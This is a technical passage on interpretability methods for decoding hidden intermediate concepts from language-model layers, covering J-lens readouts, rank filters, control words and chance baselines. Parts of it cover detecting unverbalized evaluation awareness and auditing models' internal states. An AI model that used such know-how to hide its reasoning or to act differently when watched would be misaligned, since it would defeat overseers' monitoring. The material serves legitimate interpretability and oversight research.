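Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares two layers. Let X and Y contain the lens directions at each layer, one row per token, with the average row subtracted from each row. Linear CKA is ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖), where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. It is close to 1 when tokens with similar directions at one layer also have similar directions at the other.

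| Measure | Early layers | Middle layers | Last layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k agreement with the next token | Near zero | Small step up, then a slow rise | Steep jump |
| Excess kurtosis | Near zero | High | Falls |
| Persistence across positions | Near chance | High | Falls back towards chance |
| Effective dimension | Low | Sharp rise at the start | Second, smaller rise |
| CKA | A block of similar layers | A long second block | A small third block |

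The measures place the middle regime between about 38% and 92% of the model's depth. Gurnee and colleagues call the three regimes sensory, workspace and motor, by analogy with the brain. The model's weights show a similar pattern. Before the middle regime, the next MLP block amplifies lens directions and random directions about equally. Within it, the block amplifies lens directions up to about ten times as strongly as random ones, and the difference shrinks again near the end.

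These percentages are approximate because the study used 25 evenly spaced layers, renumbered from 0 to 100. Neighbouring samples are about four points apart, and only two lie beyond 92. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that skipping layers makes the boundaries look sharper, and that some models change more gradually.

The middle band also contains some upcoming output, since the readout's agreement with the output rises slowly throughout it. In another experiment, the model had to think of a sport and then name it. Just before it answered "Soccer", that word was prominent in the readout at the band's last layer. Across fourteen categories, the readout's ranking of the candidate answers matched the output's ranking more closely towards the end of the band. Finding a word inside the band is therefore only weak evidence that it isn't upcoming output.

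### Checks that do not use the lens

All the measures in the table come from the J-lens, so the boundary at 38% could simply be the depth at which the lens starts to work. Gurnee and colleagues tested this by giving the model a blend of two words.

The researchers took sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___" and filled the gap with the mixture

(1 − α) e_B + α e_A

where e_A and e_B are the embeddings, or starting vectors, of two country names. They used sixteen pairs of countries and forty sentences, and moved α from 0 to 1. At every layer they then measured how far the residual stream had moved from its state for pure B towards its state for pure A:

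share_ℓ(α) = (h_ℓ(α) − h_ℓ(0)) · (h_ℓ(1) − h_ℓ(0)) / ‖h_ℓ(1) − h_ℓ(0)‖²

The share is 0 for pure B and 1 for pure A, and calculating it doesn't require a lens. In the early layers, the share rose smoothly with α, so a blended input gave a blended vector. From about layer 38 onward, it stayed near 0 or 1 and switched abruptly at some threshold, as if the model were representing only one country.

The J-lens readouts fit this pattern. Before layer 38, a country name appeared for clear inputs but not for ambiguous ones. By layer 38, one of the two names appeared even for the most ambiguous mixtures.

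This is good evidence that something changes in the model itself at the start of the band. It doesn't confirm the end of the band, which matters more for separating internal content from output, because the switch between countries stayed about equally sharp in all later layers, with no visible change near 92.

Haim and McNamee (2026) looked for the late boundary by intervening on the residual stream. In *Depth-Wise Emergence of Prediction-Centric Geometry in Large Language Models*, they gave three open models with seven to eight billion parameters prompts of the form "Four months from March is". They averaged the vectors for each month and added the difference between two averages to the residual stream. One version of the edit changed the starting month at its own position in the prompt, and the other changed the predicted month at the last position, where the model produces its answer.

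Editing the starting month had its main effect in roughly the first two thirds of the layers, and editing the prediction had its main effect in the last third. The two edits act at different positions, so part of this switch may just reflect when attention moves the month to the end of the prompt. Still, the result suggests that in these models the answer is in place at the last position well before 92% of the way through the layers.

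Gupta and colleagues ran a similar check on Pythia-6.9B. While the model processed a multiple-choice question, they replaced the vector at the answer position with one from a question about whether a text was positive or negative. When they did this in the early layers, the model still answered with A, B, C or D, but in later layers it answered "positive" or "negative". On average, the switch happened at the depth where the tuned lens first ranked all the valid options above everything else, so the intervention confirmed the lens's result, at least for this task.

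### When the right answer disappears

Convergence on the output is not always steady. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (Datta, Marreddy and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where the middle layers contain a better answer than the one the model gives. A middle-layer word that disagrees with the output may therefore be a better answer, rather than a separate concept or a rough draft.

They asked open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families to count letters, with prompts such as "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is". The correct answers were evenly divided among 1, 2 and 3, and the models did little better than chance. Qwen2.5-3B nearly always answered "1", while Llama 3.2 3B spread its answers almost evenly.

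Datta and colleagues then trained probes, simple classifiers that predict a property from a model's internal vectors. At the last token of the word, the probes recovered the correct count with more than 80% accuracy in most layers, even for words absent from the probes' training data. They also recovered it when the model went on to answer wrongly. At the last token of the whole prompt, where the model makes its prediction, accuracy on Qwen2.5-3B stayed below 80%.

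To find where the correct answer lost out, the researchers applied the logit lens and tracked

Δ_p = P(answer the model gave) − P(correct answer)

The gap widened mostly in the last two layers. In Qwen2.5-3B, the final layer's attention shifted about 9% of the probability away from the correct answer on average, and its MLP shifted another 8%. In Llama 3.2 3B, nearly all of the effect came from the final MLP, which shifted about 7.5%. Versions with seven to nine billion parameters and versions trained to follow instructions showed the same pattern.

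The probe results are convincing evidence that the count is present in the model, but the evidence for late suppression is weaker. Datta and colleagues computed the gap only on prompts that the model got wrong, so it had to be positive at the end. The logit lens may also give every digit a low probability in the middle layers, in which case no gap could appear until late, whatever the model was doing. An intervention on Qwen2.5-3B provides better support. When the researchers replaced the activity of one attention head in the last layer with its activity on a prompt with the correct count, the model's preference for that count fell. Some of the errors may also have a simpler cause, since part of the information never seems to reach the last position.

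A decoded word can be absent from the output and still be part of the model's choice of output. If the middle layers decode to "3" but the model outputs "1", for example, the "3" is a rival answer to the same question. A convergence plot of this case would look much as it does for a hidden reasoning step, with low agreement in the middle layers and a jump at the end.

### What the curves leave open

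Comparing the readout only with the next token misses cases where it predicts later tokens. Huang and Wang (2026), in *Probing the "Conscious" Mind*, applied a J-lens to models that take both images and text. One of these models described a picture that contained a green vintage suitcase. After "green", its next token was "vintage", but "suitcase" was already prominent in the middle layers. A convergence study would count this as a disagreement, even though the readout matched the output two words ahead. Researchers can catch such cases by letting the model finish its answer and comparing the readout with every token in it.

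The start of the band has a different problem. The J-lens finds little in the first third of Sonnet 4.5, and Gurnee and colleagues leave open whether those layers lack such content or the lens fails to detect it. The R-lens detects some concepts much earlier, which gives some reason to suspect the J-lens. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, a 2026 study of the language model Minerva-7B, also reports detections outside the middle. The J-lens found a word that the model had suppressed on 14 prompts in the first 35% of depth, 23 and 25 in the next two bands, and 17 in the last 6%.

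The band also does not carry over from one model to another. Huang and Wang estimated it in nine models from three families and measured top-8 agreement just before each model answered a question about an image. In all nine, agreement rose mainly inside the estimated band, whereas in Sonnet 4.5 it rose steeply after the band. This may be partly because Huang and Wang measured agreement only where the answer was due, while Gurnee and colleagues averaged it over running text. Whatever the cause, a "workspace" layer in one study may contain much more upcoming output than one in another.

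The measures can also disagree within one model. In the Gemma 3 models, the lens directions stayed similar across much of the network. Their effective dimension rose only near the output in the 4- and 27-billion-parameter versions and stayed low throughout the 12-billion version. Agreement still rose sharply in all three, so someone relying only on the geometry of the lens directions could easily have missed the transition.

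### Choosing layers and positions in advance

A readout produces a ranked list for every layer and every position, so a long prompt offers thousands of chances to find a suggestive word. Gurnee and colleagues had Sonnet 4.5 read lists of unrelated words and counted a word as present if it reached the top 25 at any layer of the band. By that rule, about six of the words read so far were present at a time, compared with only one or two at any single layer. Control words therefore need to be searched for across as many layers and positions as the word of interest.

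The simplest protection is to fix the layers before looking at the results. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) applies the published band of 38–92% to a model with 63 fitted lens layers, which gives layers 24 to 58, and averages each score over those layers. The study's own labels could not influence this choice, but the band came from a different model, so plotting agreement on the new model first would be wise.

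Another option is to choose the layers by applying a written rule to separate development data. *Silent Dissent* (Ni and Zou, 2026) did this and registered layers 17–23 of 32 for one model and 52–55 of 64 for another. But for those two models, the rule selected layers where the J-lens had clearly beaten the logit lens on the development data, which gives the J-lens an advantage in any later comparison of the two.

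Choosing positions is harder, because the relevant information may be concentrated at a few tokens in a long text. Dimofte, Bau and colleagues (2026), in *Model Internals Speak Volumes*, propose a measure they call loudness. Researchers first collect a set V of tokens that express a subject, such as "left", "up" and "horizontal" for direction of movement. The loudness of that subject at a given layer and position is

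log Σ_{v∈V} q_ℓ(v)

the logarithm of the total probability that the J-lens gives to those tokens. The layer with the highest average loudness and the loudest positions within it can then serve as the places to look, without any labelled data.

Dimofte and colleagues tested this on two open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, as they navigated small grids. At points in the model's written reasoning, probes predicted which of four directions it would choose if it had to answer immediately. Chance accuracy was 25%. On GPT-OSS-20B, a linear probe trained on random positions reached 65.5% at other random positions and 75.1% at loud ones. Loudness helped much less in choosing a layer. Selecting by loudness gave layer 15, where probes did slightly worse than at layer 17, and accuracy barely changed between layers 11 and 20. Dimofte and colleagues acknowledge that for this subject, loudness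 is not clearly better than taking a middle layer.

The correct labels in this test were the model's own answers, so the probes might have been detecting upcoming output. Dimofte and colleagues therefore repeated the test using a label taken from the grid, which was whether the goal lay to the left or right of the model. Accuracy again rose with loudness, from 60% in the quietest tenth of positions to 91% in the loudest for one linear probe on GPT-OSS-20B. This makes it less likely that the probes were detecting only upcoming output, though a model whose goal lies to the left will often go left.

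Loudness helps show where to look, but not what the model has represented there. When Dimofte and colleagues used the J-lens itself to pick the direction, it was correct only 26.6% of the time on GPT-OSS-20B, barely above chance. Loud positions may also be more likely to contain forecasts of upcoming words, because the model keeps writing direction words as it reasons about a route. Loudness was still linked to accuracy after they removed every written direction word and the two tokens on either side of it. That excludes forecasts of a direction word one or two tokens ahead, but a loud position may still contain a forecast of one later in the same sentence.

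## Filtering decoded words by their rank in the output

Even in well-chosen middle layers, some decoded words are ones the model is about to output. A simple way to remove them is to look up each word in the model's output distribution and discard it if it ranks high there.

Write r_{ℓ,t}(w) for the rank of token w in the readout at layer ℓ and position t, where 1 is the top rank. Write o_t(w) for its rank in the model's final next-token distribution at that position. The rank filter keeps w if

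r_{ℓ,t}(w) ≤ k and o_t(w) > m

Here is the filter applied to the spider prompt with k = m = 10. The ranks are invented for illustration.

| Token | Readout rank | Output rank | Kept? | Likely origin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| spider | 2 | 400 | Yes | Intermediate or association |
| 8 | 5 | 1 | No | Next token |
| eight | 4 | 35 | Yes | Next token in another form |
| legs | 7 | 90 | Yes | Prompt |

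The filter correctly removes "8" but keeps "eight" and "legs". A second rule, which discards any word found in the prompt, removes "legs". Removing "eight" requires a broader definition of output.

### Choosing the two cutoffs

A larger k picks up weaker concepts but also more noise. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* uses a cutoff of 10 in some experiments and 25 in others. To check the choice of 25, Gurnee and colleagues tried different cutoffs near the end of their 80-word lists. At each cutoff, they counted how many of the words already read passed and how many control words, absent from the prompt, also passed. Their main findings held across cutoffs. A sensible way to set k for a new model is to run the same check and choose a value at which the words of interest pass much more often than control words.

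The output cutoff m can keep likely words and discard unlikely ones. With m = 10, the filter may keep a token at rank 11 whose probability is as high as 1/11, or about 9%, since the ten tokens above it must be at least as likely. But if the model gives "8" a probability of 99%, the other nine tokens in the top ten share at most 1%, and the filter still discards them all. A limit on probability, such as discarding w only if the model gives it at least 1%, avoids both problems.

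The filter is especially likely to discard real intermediate steps when they are the same kind of thing as the answer. To answer "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", a model may compute 21 and 42 before it gets to 49. All three are two-digit numbers, so 42 could easily be among the ten most likely outputs, and the filter would then discard it. Questions whose intermediate and answer are different kinds of thing, such as an animal and a number, mostly avoid this problem. Where such questions aren't possible, a discarded word should count as undecided, because an intervention may still show that the model uses it.

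### Which output to compare with

Comparing decoded words with the next-token distribution takes the least extra computation, since the model already produces that distribution. The distribution has to come from the model's last layer. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) notes that J-lens readouts don't directly measure the next-token distribution, so a late-layer readout can't replace it.

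A word the model will output three tokens later can pass this comparison. In Huang and Wang's example of the green vintage suitcase, the filter would keep "suitcase" after "green" if it ranked 11th or lower as the next word. Positions inside the prompt have a similar problem. At "webs", the model is predicting "is", so an "8" decoded there would pass even though it is the final answer. For these positions, the comparison should include the next-token distribution where the answer begins.

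To catch later words, researchers can sample many complete answers from the model and discard every decoded word that appears in any of them. If a word appears in a share s of possible answers, n samples will all miss it with probability (1 − s)^n. For a word that appears in 5% of answers, that probability is 36% with 20 samples and just under 5% with 60. This stricter filter also discards intermediates that the model mentions when explaining its answer. For example, it discards "spider" if one sample continues "because spiders have eight legs". Asking for a one-word answer prevents most of these losses.

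A recorded response can replace the samples. Du, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *REVEAL*, took transcripts in which a strong model, GPT-5.6-sol, worked through tasks with tools. They replayed the text through smaller open models and applied the J-lens just before each recorded response. Let Y be the set of distinct content tokens in that response and N the size of the vocabulary. Their measure is

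V = (1/|Y|) Σ_{y∈Y} [ 1 − (r(y) − 1)/(N − 1) ]

V is 1 when a single response token ranks first in the readout, and it averages 0.5 if the ranks are random. The smaller model has not yet read the response at that point, so a high V can't come from copying the response.

V measures how well the readout predicts the response. Du and colleagues use it to pair similar moments from successful and failed attempts, and derive a steering direction from the differences between them. They don't use it to filter words, but the same set Y could serve as a list of words to discard. However, GPT-5.6-sol wrote the responses, so they may differ from what the smaller model would have said. A long response also contains so many different words that discarding all of them could remove genuine intermediates.

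V can also be high when the tokens it scores are too far down the list for someone reading the top to see. In a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a token at rank 1,001 still contributes 0.99.

### Word families and control words

The "eight" in the table passed because the filter treats it as unrelated to "8". The remedy is to filter whole families of tokens, which include synonyms, translations, capitalised forms and pieces of words. For a family C, the rule becomes

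min_{w∈C} r_{ℓ,t}(w) ≤ k and min_{w∈C} o_t(w) > m

so one likely member is enough to discard the family. Word pieces matter because a vocabulary often lacks the complete word. The list of test-related tokens that Gurnee and colleagues compiled contains "fictional" and "simulation" but also "fict", "simul" and "hypoth".

A larger word family is more likely to have a member in the top k by chance, so a comparison family should have about as many words, of similar frequency. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* takes this approach. It adds up the J-lens probabilities of a set of evaluation words, does the same for a set of control words, and measures how well each total distinguishes cases with the behaviour of interest from cases without it. If the control words do this equally well, the result is not specific to the evaluation words.

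Control words can also be part of the score itself. To measure whether a model suspects a test, Gurnee and colleagues used

mean_{w∈C} log q_ℓ(w) − mean_{v∈K} log q_ℓ(v)

averaged over the middle band, where q_ℓ is the readout, C contains "fictional" and "simulation", and K contains a hundred unrelated words such as "recipe" and "guitar". Each log-probability is the token's raw score minus a constant that depends on the whole vocabulary. The subtraction cancels this constant, so a readout that is flat overall no longer lowers the score.

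But the control words are mostly concrete nouns, and the two target words are abstract. An abstract topic could raise the score without any suspicion of a test. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that an ordinary conversation about novels could too. Better controls would be words like "theoretical" or "historical", which occur in similar texts but don't imply a test. For the same reason, hit@100 for an intermediate means little without hit@100 for a comparable control entity.

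### Removing only the words that pass

Gurnee and colleagues built a rank filter into an ablation, an experiment that removes part of a model's activity to see what stops working. At each token position, they found the ten most active J-lens directions and removed the residual stream's component along them. They spared any token among the ten likeliest outputs of the clean run, which is the same computation without the edit. The aim was to disturb the model's reasoning without also removing the words it was about to say. The light, medium and heavy versions covered different ranges of layers. (The same cutoff appears in one of their swap experiments, which installs only words at output rank 11 or lower.)

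They tested Sonnet 4.5 on fourteen tasks, with the smaller Haiku 4.5 for comparison.

| Tasks | Result |
|---|---|
| Multiple-choice knowledge questions, odd-one-out, finding answers in a passage, sentiment, judging grammar | At or near the normal score, even under heavy ablation |
| Caesar ciphers, analogies, summaries, trivia, two-hop questions, translation, sonnets | Well below normal Haiku 4.5 |
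| School maths problems with written-out reasoning | Much more robust than the same problems answered directly |
| School maths problems answered directly | Larger loss than with written-out reasoning |

Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the model can still parse and classify text without these directions, but struggles to use a concept it has inferred to produce an answer. The maths results fit this, since a model that writes down its steps has less to hold internally.

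The two-hop questions give the best evidence because the answer is the next token, which the exemption protects. Heavy ablation reduced accuracy on them to nearly zero. For summaries, translations and sonnets, the exemption is too narrow because it protects only the next token at each position, not a noun three words later or a rhyme at the end of the line. The ablation may therefore have removed plans for the output along with reasoning. Even on two-hop questions, the exemption could protect "8" and still remove "eight". Repeating the experiment with an exemption for every word in the clean run's full answer, and for synonyms of those words, would show how much of the damage remains.

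As a control, Gurnee and colleagues removed random directions over the medium range of layers, then measured performance on the two-hop questions and how often the model's top next token stayed the same in ordinary text. This control is fair only if the edits are equal in size. In a residual stream with 1,600 dimensions, ten random directions contain on average only about 0.6% of a vector's squared length. The ten most active lens directions contain more, because the researchers picked them for being active. Removing random directions could therefore be harmless just because it removes so little.

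In a related experiment on how Claude models describe their own experience, Gurnee and colleagues did use control edits of the same size. Removing the ten strongest lens directions in the first third of the band sharply reduced experiential language, while the control edits left it near normal. The size of the disturbance therefore doesn't explain the effect, at least for that behaviour.

### "Thinking" in a model's account of itself

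In the same experiment, Gurnee and colleagues also compared the unablated model's readout with its output. While the model narrated its stream of consciousness, "thinking" was among the readout's ten highest-ranked tokens at 58% of slots, where a slot is one layer at one position. "Thoughts" was in the top ten at 23% of slots, "feeling" at 17% and "conscious" at 7%. All four words were much rarer in the output distribution at the same positions, and they infer that the readout doesn't just reflect what the model is saying.

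Most of these hits can't be explained by the next token, because no word is the likely next token at more than half of all positions in fluent text. But they could still reflect later output, since a narration about thought is likely to contain "thinking" every few sentences and the J-lens is sensitive to later output by design. The prompt also asks about the model's thoughts, which could keep the topic active throughout. A stricter count would exclude every position where "thinking" or a related word occurs in, say, the next fifty tokens. If the rate stayed near 58%, upcoming output would no longer be a good explanation, though the topic of the prompt still could be.

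### How many hits to expect by chance

The filter doesn't correct for the number of layers and positions that a researcher searches. As an illustration, suppose a control word unrelated to the prompt passes in 2% of cells, and the grid has 25 layers and 40 positions, which makes 1,000 cells. If the cells were independent, the probability of at least one hit would be

1 − 0.98^1000 ≈ 0.999999998

and the average number of hits would be 20. Finding "threat" or "secret" somewhere in such a grid therefore proves very little, if those words pass as often as the control word.

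To keep the chance of any false hit at 5%, the rate per cell must be at most

1 − 0.95^(1/1000) ≈ 0.00005

or one in 20,000 instead of one in 50. A researcher can get there by lowering k until control words pass that rarely, or can shrink the grid by choosing the layer and position in advance. If any of fifty different words would have seemed striking, there are 50,000 chances for a false hit, and the limit falls to about one in a million.

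Real cells aren't independent, because neighbouring layers contain nearly the same vector and a topic can stay in the readout for many tokens. If hits always came in blocks of ten cells, the grid would behave like 100 independent blocks, each with a 2% chance of a hit. The probability of at least one hit would drop to 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%, and the limit would loosen to roughly one in 2,000 per block.

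Correlation between cells, however, makes a count of hits weaker evidence. If the cells are independent, the count has a standard deviation of √(1000 · 0.02 · 0.98) ≈ 4.4, so 35 hits would be more than three standard deviations above the expected 20. If the cells hit or miss together in blocks of ten, the standard deviation is about 14, and 35 hits would not be unusual. Gurnee and colleagues instructed an automated auditor to treat an idea as more credible if it appears across several layers or nearby positions. That helps against noise confined to one layer, but ten adjacent layers with the same word may be closer to one observation than to ten.

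Comparing the target word with control words makes it unnecessary to estimate the size of the blocks. The researcher chooses the target in advance, along with 199 control words of similar frequency and type, and records the best readout rank that each word reaches anywhere in the grid. If b control words rank at least as well as the target, the p-value is (1 + b)/200. The control words are read from the same correlated layers, so the comparison already accounts for the correlation. If the researcher noticed the target only during the scan, the test needs new prompts.

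Published examples are often found by scanning too. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) uses a passage containing "the heavy thud of a boot connecting with a sphere", which avoids the word "ball". At one middle-layer cell, the J-lens gives the unnamed sport a probability of 0.54, while the logit lens gives fragments of punctuation at around 0.001. A probability of 0.54 is a much stronger result than a place in the top ten, but the study selected a high-probability cell to illustrate a pattern, so the example can't show how often such readouts occur. The boot and the sphere may also suggest the sport by association alone.

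### Filler tokens and unfair thresholds

Some tokens rank high in readouts whatever the text is about. The trimmed lens on GPT-2, for instance, ranked commas and spaces highest on every prompt. A comma passes the filter whenever ten other tokens are more likely to come next. Gurnee and colleagues found the same problem with full words, a small set of which ranked near the top of the template lens on many transcripts where they had no apparent relevance. Deleting these words from the lens's vocabulary worked, though Gurnee and colleagues call the fix unprincipled.

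A more general remedy is to rank tokens by how unusual their scores are. Each token's log q_ℓ(w) is averaged over many unrelated prompts, and this average is subtracted from its value at the position of interest. A token that is always prominent then scores close to zero. In the self-narration study, Gurnee and colleagues similarly chose which words to display by how much more often they appeared than they did on prompts unrelated to experience.

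Thresholds can also exaggerate a small difference between two lenses. If one lens always ranks the intermediate 9th and another always ranks it 12th, hit@10 is 100% for the first and 0% for the second. A probability threshold can mislead even when both lenses give the right word. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* includes an example from Huginn-0125, a looped transformer, which runs the same layers repeatedly. In this example, the logit lens gives the right word at every step but with low probability, while the J-lens concentrates probability on it. A cutoff of 0.5 could therefore count a success for the J-lens and a failure for the logit lens.

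Gurnee and colleagues scored each lens by the area under its curve of pass@k against log k, which avoids choosing a single cutoff. They scaled the area so that a lens that always ranks the intermediate first scores 1. This score may still be biased toward lenses whose top tokens change a lot between layers, because pass@k counts a hit at any layer and these lenses get more chances at a lucky one. Setting k separately for each lens, so that control words pass equally often, would correct for this.

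Comparing ranks between versions of a model requires similar care. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* uses a J-lens fitted on the base version of Olmo 3 7B, an open model, to read both that version and three later training stages. A word might drop out of the top ten in a later version because the model has changed, or because the old lens no longer fits. The study therefore includes a calibration test of how much the decoding step after the lens affects the reported ranks. Refitting the lens at each stage would be another useful check.

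### Concepts longer than one token

The filter can only test words that the lens can show. In an example from *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (Gong, Huang and Wang, 2026), a model has to name the boundary around an object whose gravity can trap light. It should identify a black hole before it answers "event horizon". In Llama 3.1 8B, the J-lens ranks "black" eighth, but this could equally begin "black coffee". Gurnee and colleagues found that the J-lens recovers far fewer intermediates as their names get longer, and that averaging the scores of a name's tokens doesn't help. Their template lens works about equally well at all lengths but needs its list of words in advance.

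Gong and colleagues propose Concept Lens, which doesn't use a fixed list. It takes tokens from the J-lens ranking as possible first tokens and has the model complete each one, with the original prompt as context. To test a candidate such as "black hole", it prompts the model to keep the concept in mind while reading "The capital of France is Paris". The activations over that neutral sentence, minus their usual background, give a direction for the concept. Concept Lens compares the effect of this direction with the original vector and ranks the candidate alongside ordinary tokens.

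Across 2,400 prompts and five models, the hidden concept reached the top ten in at least one layer of the middle band in 36.6% of cases when starting from the J-lens and 54.5% when starting from the R-lens, compared with 21.7% for the template lens. When Gong and colleagues added the correct concept to the candidates by hand, the figure rose to between 80.2% and 98.8%, depending on the model and lens. Most failures therefore occurred because the right phrase was not among the candidates.

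These figures count a hit at any layer, so they need a chance baseline. Gong and colleagues calculate one by shuffling the ranking of tokens and candidates independently at every layer and applying the same rule. Independent shuffles produce more chance hits than correlated layers would, which makes this part of the baseline strict. But under a random shuffle, "black hole" and "tax return" are equally likely to rank high on a prompt about gravity. A baseline of wrong but related phrases, such as "neutron star", would be harder to beat and more informative.

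Much of the decoded concept may also come from the prompt. Given the prompt and the correct first token, the models completed the full concept 89.9% of the time, which suggests that "black hole" is easy to guess from the text. The later comparison with the original vector guards against pure guesses, but a phrase merely associated with the prompt could still match.

Applying the rank filter to such phrases requires the output probability of the whole phrase:

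P(black hole) = P(black) · P(hole | black)

If the filter checked only the first token, it would discard "black hole" whenever the model was about to write "black coffee".

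## Holding the output fixed while the hidden concept changes

A rank filter removes "8" from the readout of the spider prompt but keeps "spider", which may still be a by-product of the upcoming "8". Researchers can check this with a fixed-output control, which compares prompts that have the same output but need different intermediate concepts, such as the earlier "spider" and "oxygen" prompts.

### Information beyond the output

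Let Z be the intermediate and R the readout, and let B be everything known about the output, which means the next-token distribution and the text the model goes on to write. If R shows a hidden step, it should still carry information about Z once B is known. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, give a measure for questions of this kind:

I_V(R → Z | B) = H_V(Z | B) − H_V(Z | B, R)

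H_V(Z | B) is the uncertainty about Z that remains when the best predictor in a chosen family V, such as linear classifiers, sees only B. To estimate the difference, a researcher trains one classifier on B and another on B and R together, then subtracts their scores. Suppose the intermediate is "spider" or "octopus" with equal probability and the output is the same for both. With B alone, one bit of uncertainty remains. If adding R lets a well-calibrated classifier name the animal with 95% confidence, the uncertainty falls to about 0.29 bits, so the readout contributes 0.71 bits.

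Restricting the predictor to a family V matters because a predictor with unlimited power could identify the prompt from the output distribution and work out the animal from the prompt, so the readout would add no information. Identifying the prompt is possible because an output distribution contains around a hundred thousand numbers, and two prompts almost never produce exactly the same ones.

A probe's performance on its own is a poor guide to how much hidden states add beyond the output. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) tested classifiers that use hidden states to detect wrong answers, and scored them by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive case ranks above a randomly chosen negative one. Hidden states alone worked better on a task about whether an identifier exists in a knowledge base than on multiple-choice questions. But adding them to a baseline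 built from the output raised AUROC by only 0.0016 for a Qwen model and 0.0040 for a Llama model on the identifier task, compared with 0.0289 and 0.0596 on the multiple-choice questions. The baseline was already nearly perfect on the identifier task.

### Why the same top answer is not enough

The simplest way to hold the output fixed is to choose prompts with the same top token, but Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) found in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* that this can miss a lot. They asked Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model, whether each of 1,200 conclusions followed from its premises. The model answered YES every time, although only half of the conclusions followed.

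The model answered YES for every conclusion, but its output distribution still contained most of the information about validity that a probe found in a middle layer. The probe separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.964. The model's score for YES minus its score for NO was always positive, but it tended to be higher for valid conclusions and separated them from invalid ones with an AUROC of 0.887. The probe's advantage was 0.076, and only 0.008 in the 8-billion-parameter version.

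Two prompts that are both answered "8" can still have different output distributions. One might give "8" a probability of 95% and put "6" second, while the other gives it 70% and puts "10" second. A lens that only predicted the output would produce different readouts for them. Researchers should therefore keep only pairs whose whole distributions are close.

Requiring the output distributions to match exactly would be too strict. Layers only add to the residual stream, so an intermediate concept could leave a faint trace in the last layer, perhaps by lifting "spider" from rank 5,000 to rank 90 while its probability stays below one in a million. Conditioning on that trace would remove some of the signal the researcher is looking for. It seems more sensible to match only the tokens with a realistic chance of appearing, say those above 1%, and to report any trace among less likely tokens separately.

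The continuation needs to be matched too. When Villuri and colleagues had models write out their conclusions in full, ten simple features of the visible text, such as its length and completeness, predicted correctness at least as well as the probes did. Asking for one-word answers helps here, as it does with the rank filter.

### A two-by-two design

An octopus has eight arms and a spider has eight legs, so asking how many limbs each has can give the same answer. Asking how many hearts each has gives different answers, because a spider has one and an octopus has three.

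| | Question about legs or arms | Question about hearts |
|---|---|---|
| The animal that spins webs | 8 | 1 |
| The sea animal that opens jars | 8 | 3 |

For each prompt, let s be the log-probability of "spider" in the readout minus the average log-probability of some unrelated animals. Subtracting the other animals corrects for prompts that make every animal more prominent. The explanations then predict different patterns:

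| Why "spider" is in the readout | Webs, answer 8 | Jars, answer 8 | Webs, answer 1 | Jars, answer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By-product of the "8" | High | High | Low | Low |
| Intermediate | High | Low | High | Low |
| Association with "webs" | High | Low | High | Low |
| Intermediate, plus some effect of the "8" | Highest | Slightly raised | High | Low |

Suppose the four scores, in natural logarithms, are 5.1, 0.9, 4.5 and 0.3. (These numbers are invented.) With the output fixed at "8", changing the animal changes the score by

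5.1 − 0.9 = 4.2

With the animal fixed as a spider, changing the answer changes it by

5.1 − 4.5 = 0.6

Relative to the other animals, "spider" is then about 67 times as probable when the prompt is about a spider, but only 1.8 times as probable when the answer is 8. The readout therefore depends mainly on the animal and slightly on the output. The 4.2 has to be calculated from the left-hand column of the design, because only that column holds the output fixed. Repeating the calculation for "octopus" should give the reverse pattern. A serious test would use dozens of such pairs.

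The design can't distinguish an intermediate from an association, because the word "webs" is present whenever the intermediate is "spider". One remedy is to keep "webs" in the prompt but change the animal's role, as in "The number of legs on the animal that gets caught in webs is", where the intermediate is "fly". If association explains the readout, "spider" should be about as prominent as before, whereas a readout of the intermediate should move towards "fly".

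### Traces of the prompt

This concern applies to any position late in a prompt. In *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, Shalev Merin (2026) made ten copies of each of a set of word problems, differing only in a single digit. At the last token of the prompt, a probe that compared the copies identified the digit with an average accuracy of 79–88% in three models and at least 92% in a fourth, compared with 10% for guessing. Ordinary probes, which see one prompt at a time, reached 12–27%. In one of the models, the digit and a colour word were both readable even when they came from an irrelevant sentence.

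Every token that Shalev Merin varied affected the representation at the last position, so the readouts for webs and jars could differ there even if the model never identified an animal.

For arithmetic, the study sets a limit on the probe accuracy that such traces can explain. If a vector holds only separate traces of two inputs, f(a) + g(b), a linear probe on it can do no better than the same probe given a and b directly. Accuracy above that limit means that the model has combined the inputs, but not necessarily that it has computed their sum, because a general mixture of a and b would make a + b and a − b equally readable. The study next keeps the numbers but changes the operation, for instance from "gave her" to "took", and tests whether the readable quantity changes from a + b to a − b.

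*Copied, Mixed or Computed?* also includes a fixed-output control. In two-step problems of the form answer = k ± b, it paired prompts that had the same answer but different values of k and the intermediate b. Replacing the entire residual stream at the end of the equation that determines b with the partner prompt's produced the answer expected from a transferred b in 87% of pairs. Transferring only the copied input digit produced that answer in 88% of pairs, while transferring the directions for b with the copies removed produced it in 4%. The output could not explain the effect because the paired answers were equal, but almost all of the effect came from an input digit.

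### Copying one sentence while thinking of another subject

An easier way to fix the output is to dictate it. In one Anthropic experiment, Sonnet 4.5 copied a sentence about a painting while "orange" could be read from the model's middle layers. Under a different instruction, it copied the same sentence while evaluating 3² − 2. Partway through the word "crookedly", the readout changed from "arithmetic" and "math" to "nine" and then "seven".

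The model writes the same sentence under either instruction, so this controls for the whole answer as well as the next token. The arithmetic version is more convincing because "nine" followed by "seven" matches the order of the calculation, whereas "orange" goes with "citrus" in any text about fruit.

Gurnee and colleagues repeated the experiment many times and counted a trial as a success if the target ranked first at any layer and position. The success rate was about zero without an instruction to think about the target, but with one it was substantial and tended to increase with model size.

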